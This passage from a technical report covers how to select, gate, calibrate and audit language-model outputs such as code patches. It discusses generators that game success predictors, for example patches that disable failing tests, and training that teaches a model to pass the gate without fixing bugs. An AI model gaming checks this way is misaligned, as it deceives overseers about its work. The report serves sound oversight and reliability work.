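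Cautious rules favor outputs that look familiar, while ensembles favor outputs that predictors agree on. Both will therefore favor a wrong output if it is of a common kind that similar predictors all overrate. Cautious rules can also reject a correct patch just because it fixes the bug in an unusual way.

### Comparing the rules

The table applies when the developer tunes each rule's strength where possible. Tuning requires some labelled outputs, even for rules that can run without them.

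| Rule | Data needed | Compute per prompt | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with tuned n | Scores and true success for a sample of outputs | n outputs, often few | n is too large for some prompts and too small for others |
| Soft best-of-n | The same, to choose λ | n outputs | Extreme raw scores still win, unless the developer uses percentiles |
| Best-of-Poisson | The same, to choose μ | μ + 1 outputs on average | As for best-of-n with that average |
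| Early stopping | Scores only | Between 32 outputs and the full budget | More than half of the lost accuracy in tests |
| Pessimism | Labels to choose β | At least on the order of 1/β outputs, for scores between 0 and 1 | Bad outputs can become up to about M times as common |
| Caution | Unlabelled outputs from the generator | n outputs, with roughly double the scoring cost | Familiar wrong outputs pass, and unusual correct ones may not |
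| Ensemble | Training data for several predictors | n outputs, each scored several times | Mistakes that the predictors share |
| Quantilizer | A generator whose ordinary outputs are acceptable | Several times 1/q outputs | Bad outputs can become up to 1/q times as common |

For a developer with labels, the simplest choice is best-of-n with a carefully chosen n. Pessimism or a quantilizer is worth the extra compute when rare outputs could do serious harm, because the labels will probably include few or no examples of them. Early stopping suits a developer who already draws thousands of outputs per prompt and wants to draw fewer.

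### Errors that no selection rule can repair

All of these rules work best when overrated outputs are rare. Suppose that in the patch example, 30% of the patches, instead of 0.1%, switch off the failing test, while 40% are still correct. With 1,000 draws, best-of-n and the quantilizer would return an overrated patch almost every time. Soft best-of-n would do so 85% of the time and pessimism 77%. All four would do worse than picking a patch at random, which returns an overrated one 30% of the time.

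Penalizing unfamiliar patches doesn't help, because a kind of patch that makes up 30% of the generator's output is familiar. Early stopping could easily treat the overrated patches as the correct group, since they have the highest scores. Tuning on labelled data would at least reveal the problem, as it did when Khalaf and colleagues found that the best λ was 0, which means no selection. But without selection, the developer still has the generator's original 40% success rate.

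Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, turns this limitation into a condition for using quantilizers. Carey argues that people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. Without that condition, good performance cannot be assured. The corresponding condition for a success predictor is that it detects the generator's common mistakes. A developer can check this on a fairly small random sample of labelled outputs.

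Training the generator on the predictor's score breaks this condition because it makes rare overrated outputs common, as in run B of the experiment by Yeung and Ramaswamy. A quantilizer or the rejection algorithm would keep the selected answers close to that generator's usual answers, which are mostly wrong.

The developer could instead measure familiarity, or set the limits, relative to an earlier version of the generator. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests a language model from before any reinforcement learning as a possible source of safe outputs. A familiarity network fitted to the earlier version's answers might also flag the new style that training produced. But a rule that keeps outputs close to the earlier version's will also limit the use of anything the generator has really learned since.

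## How can a gate's error rate be guaranteed and checked in use?

Suppose the company wants to promise that at most a share α of the patches its gate accepts are wrong. It can find a threshold that meets this target on a set of labelled patches, called the *calibration set*. The threshold may do worse on later patches, either because the calibration set was unrepresentative by chance or because the patches have changed. Statistical methods can limit the effect of chance, but the company has to keep checking outputs while the gate is in use to detect changes.

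### Setting a threshold from labelled outputs

*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple procedure for setting the threshold, named after the linear expectation constraint it uses. The developer sorts the calibration set from the highest score to the lowest and keeps a running total, subtracting α for each correct output and adding 1 − α for each wrong one. The threshold is the lowest score at which the total is −1 or less. If the total never gets that low, the gate accepts nothing.

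After k outputs, of which w are wrong, the total is w − αk. The condition is therefore the same as

w + 1 ≤ αk

In other words, the error rate has to meet the target even after adding one error to allow for the next output, whose label nobody knows yet. Here is an invented calibration set of 14 patches, with a target of α = 20%.

| Score | Label | Running total | −1 or less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Correct | −0.2 | No |
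| 0.97 | Correct | −0.4 | No |
| 0.95 | Correct | −0.6 | No |
| 0.94 | Correct | −0.8 | No |
| 0.92 | Correct | −1.0 | Yes |
| 0.91 | Correct | −1.2 | Yes |
| 0.89 | Wrong | −0.4 | No |
| 0.86 | Correct | −0.6 | No |
| 0.84 | Correct | −0.8 | No |
| 0.81 | Correct | −1.0 | Yes |
| 0.77 | Correct | −1.2 | Yes |
| 0.70 | Wrong | −0.4 | No |
| 0.62 | Wrong | 0.4 | No |
| 0.55 | Correct | 0.2 | No |

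LEC sets the threshold at 0.77, which accepts 11 of these patches, one of them wrong. The total fails at 0.89 but passes again at 0.81, so the developer has to check every score instead of stopping at the first failure. Stricter targets need more labels. Even with no errors, k has to reach 1/α, so a 1% target needs at least 100 accepted patches.

In question-answering tests, LEC's error rates, averaged over 500 random splits of the data, were just below the target. With one model and a 5% target, for example, 4.97% of accepted answers were wrong. Staying this close to the target lets the gate accept more answers. With a 14-billion-parameter model and the same target, LEC accepted 72% of the model's correct answers to trivia questions, while a more cautious method based on confidence bounds accepted 62%.

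### Choosing the threshold is also selection

Every running total in the table depends partly on luck, so a developer who takes the lowest score that passes tends to choose a threshold at which the calibration patches happened to look better than patches in general. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to choosing thresholds as well as to choosing patches.

LEC's extra error doesn't always make up for this. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, found a gap in the original proof. The proof treats the next output as interchangeable with the calibration outputs even after the developer has fitted the threshold to those alone. That step would be harmless if lowering the threshold could only move the total in one direction, but correct outputs lower the total and wrong ones raise it.

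In their counterexample, the tenth of outputs that the predictor ranks highest are all correct, the next tenth are all wrong, the next four tenths are all correct and the rest are all wrong. An exact calculation shows that, with 25 calibration outputs and a target error rate of 20%, 20.8% of the outputs accepted under LEC are wrong.

That excess is small, and it was small on real questions too. LEC exceeded its target in 21 of 60 combinations of model, question set and target, but its worst error rate at a 20% target was 20.2%. A bigger problem is that all these figures are averages over many calibration sets, while a company has only one. In the counterexample, a calibration set that happens to put the threshold at the top 30% of outputs gives an error rate of 33%.

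The correction by Wang, Ye and colleagues starts from a threshold that is known to be safe and limits how far the search can go beyond it:

1. Test a list of 20 candidate thresholds on one set of labelled outputs, and choose a safe one as the *anchor*. Its margin η is its acceptance rate times the difference between α and its error rate, estimated cautiously.
2. From the margin, calculate a number h, which is how many scores below the anchor the search may consider.
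3. On a separate set of n labelled outputs, compute the running total at the anchor and at the next h scores. Use the lowest score at which the total is 0 or less, or accept nothing if there is none.

The next output has at most an h/(n + 1) chance of falling between the anchor and the last score considered. Even if every such output were wrong, the harm would not exceed the anchor's margin as long as

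(1 − α) · h/(n + 1) ≤ η

apart from a small correction for the chance that the anchor itself fails in step 3. In one run with a 20% target, n was 2,738 and η was 0.0806, so the search could consider 275 scores.

This protection can greatly reduce the number of answers accepted. For a 32-billion-parameter model answering common-sense questions, LEC accepted almost every answer and 16% were wrong, already within the 20% target. The corrected method accepted 78%, with 8% wrong. Most of the drop in acceptance came from choosing the anchor with the largest margin. With the most lenient anchor that passed, the corrected method also accepted almost every answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model answering trivia questions, in 98 of 100 repetitions no anchor passed, and the corrected method accepted 0.4% of answers, compared with 35% for LEC.

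An older approach, Learn then Test, accepted more outputs than the corrected method in 51 of the 60 combinations. It tests a list of thresholds with confidence bounds, and its guarantee covers the particular threshold the developer ends up with. This seems the better choice for most developers. To show with 95% confidence that one threshold fixed in advance has an error rate of at most 5%, the developer needs 59 labeled accepted outputs with no errors, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Testing 20 thresholds at once with a standard correction raises this to 117 for each threshold.

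### When later outputs differ from the labelled ones

All of these guarantees assume that the calibration outputs and the later ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when this assumption is false. Their gate decided which of a model's answers to multiple-choice science questions to accept, with a target of at most 10% wrong.

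In one experiment, the calibration set had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of the later questions were hard. With a single threshold, the gate missed its target in 47% of 500 trials, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, it missed the target in none. The researchers had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which exaggerates the effect, but the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials when they used another model's confidence instead.

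The 11% is also more than double the 5% failure rate that the method was supposed to stay within. Salem and colleagues attribute the excess to the small calibration set. Selection probably contributes too, since their method takes the most lenient of 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried.

Changing the prompt did more damage. When the new prompt asked the model to reason before answering, the share of wrong answers among those the old threshold accepted rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold fitted to answers from the new prompt lowered this to 6.7%, but the acceptance rate fell from 67% to 36%.

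A gate that checks each output once does not change what the generator produces, so its guarantee can still hold. Retries change the mix of outputs, which is why they lowered precision in the earlier example with easy and hard prompts. Training the generator on accepted outputs changes what it produces.

### Reweighting old outputs

If the developer knows how the outputs have changed, the old labels can still be useful. Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 accepted patches. Of the 800 short ones, 16 are wrong, and of the 200 long ones, 30 are wrong, so the error rate is 4.6%. A new generator's accepted patches are 40% short and 60% long. The developer gives each old patch the weight

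w = (share of its kind now) / (share of its kind before)

which is 0.5 for short patches and 3 for long ones. The weighted number of errors is 16 × 0.5 + 30 × 3 = 98, so the estimated error rate is 9.8%. The estimate is less reliable than one from 1,000 new labels, because a few patches now count for a lot. It is about as precise as an unweighted estimate from 500.

The calculation assumes that long patches from the new generator are wrong as often as long patches from the old one. The developer could avoid this assumption by weighting each individual patch instead of each kind of patch, since whether a given patch fixes a given bug doesn't depend on which generator wrote it. The weight is the patch's probability under the new generator divided by its probability under the old one. But these weights can be very large for long outputs. If the new generator is 1% more likely to produce each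 of a patch's 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000. Weighting also can't account for patches that the old generator would never have written.

A further complication arises when the labelled data also helped to determine what the generator writes next. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this *feedback covariate shift*. They studied protein design, where researchers fit a model to measured proteins and use it to propose better ones. In their experiments, the chance of proposing a protein x was proportional to

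e^(λ · predicted quality of x)

so λ sets the selection pressure. The true quality of any given protein stays the same, but the proposals depend on the training data.

Their method builds on *conformal prediction*, which uses a model's errors on labelled cases to put an interval around each new prediction. The interval contains the true value with a chosen probability, here 90%. To keep that guarantee, Fannjiang and colleagues weight each training protein by its probability under the new proposals divided by its probability in the original data. They recalculate the first probability for each weight as if the model had trained on the proposed protein in place of the one being weighted, which can require refitting the model many times. A developer with plenty of data can avoid this refitting by never training on the calibration cases, because one set of ordinary weights is then enough.

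Calculating the weights requires knowing both distributions. Protein designers often know them because they chose how to generate the proteins. A company that runs its own language models can compute the corresponding probabilities, but one that uses a model through a provider often can't.

In an experiment with about 8.6 million measured variants of a viral protein, the intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time at every λ from 1 to 7. But at λ = 7, more than 17% of them were infinitely wide. Such an interval always contains the true value but is of no use to the designer, much like a gate that meets its error guarantee by rejecting every output.

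The intervals can also show when to stop selecting harder. In another experiment, on proteins that glow red, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2 the chance that a protein's whole interval lay above an existing protein's brightness began to fall.

### Limiting how far the generator can move

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the change itself. They start with a generator whose error rate is already acceptable and a newer one that may be better but is untested. The combined generator writes an output y with a probability proportional to

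min( π_new(y), β · π_safe(y) )

where π_new and π_safe are the probabilities under the two generators. A small β keeps the result close to the safe generator, and a very large β gives the new one. Suppose 1% of the safe generator's patches rewrite a whole file and 20% of the new generator's do. If we treat each kind of patch as a single output, β = 2 limits whole-file rewrites to 2.4%.

This resembles the limits that quantilizers and rejection sampling place on any one output, but labelled data determines the limit here. The developer raises β in small steps. At each step, they estimate the combined generator's error rate by reweighting the old outputs and adding a hypothetical wrong output with the largest plausible weight. They stop just before the estimate exceeds α. Unlike LEC, this search ends at the first failure, so it can't pick a higher β that passes by luck.

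The average error rate is guaranteed to stay below α plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one labelled output were different. This guarantee covers everything the combined generator writes, but not the precision of a gate placed after that generator. The developer must also have a generator that is known to be safe, know how likely each output is under every version, and have users whose requests don't change.

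In one test, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a synthetic version of protein design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. The method kept the share of rule-breaking proposals near the chosen limit. With limits above 60%, it also found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled model, probably because it wasted fewer trials. Those limits are far too loose for shipping patches, but the result shows that controlling the error rate doesn't have to make the outputs worse.

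An average guarantee allows some rounds to go badly if others go well. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) instead aim to keep the chance of exceeding α in any round below a chosen δ, such as 10%. The earlier guarantee doesn't cover the approximate weights that Prinster and colleagues used in practice, and the 2026 paper also replaces those weights.

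The new weights come from a table with a row for each round's generator and a column for each output, including an imaginary next output that counts as wrong. Each cell contains the probability that the row's generator would produce the column's output. The rows and columns are rescaled in turn until each adds up to 1, and the new generator's row then gives the weights.

Next, they simulate how far the estimated error rates might be too low, taking the worst case over all candidate generators at once. If q is the margin that covers this worst case with probability 1 − δ, a candidate is allowed only if

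estimated error rate + q ≤ α

If no candidate passes, the system uses a fallback known to be safe. Because the margin covers every candidate, the developer can choose any that passes. But the proof applies only as the number of rounds grows without limit, so it doesn't cover the first few weeks of use.

Guo and colleagues report that the method met its targets in simulations of breast cancer diagnosis and stock investment, where each round's data shaped the next round's decisions. Their two tests on language-model answers had no such feedback, because one used a fixed series of model versions and the other used a single fixed set of answers. It is therefore still unclear how well the method works for a language model that learns from its own accepted outputs.

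### Auditing a gate in use

An audit estimates the gate's current error rate without assuming that today's outputs resemble the calibration set. The company draws a random sample of accepted outputs and a smaller one of rejected outputs, and labels them with a check that the gate does not use. For patches, the check could be withheld tests or a reviewer who hasn't seen the scores.

Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 patches in a month and the gate accepts 4,000.

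| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Audited | 300 | 120 |
| Found | 12 wrong | 30 correct |
| Estimated share | 4% wrong | 25% correct |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.3% to 6.9% | 18% to 33% |
| Estimated number | 160 wrong patches shipped | 1,500 correct patches discarded |

The two samples together also let the company estimate how often the gate accepts correct and wrong patches. About 3,840 of the accepted patches and 1,500 of the rejected ones are correct, so the gate accepts about 72% of the 5,340 correct patches and 3.4% of the wrong ones. If the company audited only accepted patches, it would see a precision of 96% but not know that the gate was rejecting more than a quarter of the correct patches.

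If the company has promised an error rate of at most 5%, this audit doesn't show whether it is keeping the promise. If 4% of the sample were still wrong, the company would need to audit about 1,800 accepted patches to bring the top of the interval down to 5%. Even if it found no errors among 300 patches, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%, or 40 wrong patches in the month. The *rule of three* approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of patches audited.

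The limits are wider for smaller groups. If the 300 patches cover ten programming languages equally, a language with no errors in its 30 patches could still have an error rate of nearly 10%. Changes also take longer to detect with small audits. If the error rate doubled from 4% to 8%, comparing two monthly audits of 300 would show a statistically significant difference only about half the time.

The company can sample some patches more heavily, such as those that touch security code, if it records each patch's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. It should also keep some audit labels out of retraining and threshold setting, since reusing them would make them less independent of the gate.

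### Warning signs between audits

Some changes in the gate's records can justify an extra audit.

| Warning sign | How to measure it | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success pulls away from audited success | Average score of accepted outputs minus their audited success rate | Chance, if the audit is small |
| The acceptance rate rises without audited gains | Acceptance rate compared with the audited success rate of all outputs | The company lowered the threshold |
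| Accepted outputs become more alike | Share in the most common category, spread of lengths, repeated phrases | Users are making more similar requests |

The difference between predicted and audited success is the most direct sign, if the scores are meant as probabilities. If the accepted patches in the example score 0.97 on average, the difference is 1 percentage point, well within the audit's margin of error. If the difference keeps growing over several audits, the scores are becoming too optimistic, as the probe's did in the Countdown experiment by Yeung and Ramaswamy.

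A rising acceptance rate could mean that the generator has improved. If so, the success rate of all outputs, accepted and rejected, should rise too. If that rate stays at 53%, as in the example, while the gate goes from accepting 40% of patches to 50%, the generator has probably become better at passing the gate but not at fixing bugs.

Narrowing style takes the least work to track because no labels are needed. It was easy to see in both of the earlier training runs where it occurred. In one, careful-sounding phrases appeared in the Countdown answers, and in the other, too many of the puzzles were about sorting.

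### What audits miss

Random audits are poor at finding rare, severe errors. If one accepted patch in 10,000 opens a serious security hole, an audit of 300 has a 3% chance of including one. To have a 95% chance, the company would need to audit about 30,000. Deliberate searches, such as using security tools or having experts try to get a harmful patch past the gate, are more efficient. They can show that a dangerous kind of error exists, but not how often it occurs.

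Audits also miss errors that the auditor shares with the gate. Suppose the auditor overlooks half of the wrong patches the gate accepts, perhaps because the auditor and the gate are language models trained on similar data. The sample would then contain about 24 errors instead of the 12 found, and the true error rate would be about 8%, outside the reported interval. A larger audit with the same auditor would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

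Random labelling mistakes usually have the opposite effect when most outputs are correct, because they mark more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in a calibration set at random, the gate became so strict that its acceptance rate fell from 85% to 9%. A company would soon notice a gate that had almost stopped accepting anything. Shared errors make the gate look better than it is, so the company would not notice them from its ordinary records. It can estimate how common these errors are by having specialists re-examine a random sample of the audited patches without seeing the first verdict, or by mixing in patches with known faults and counting how many the auditor catches.
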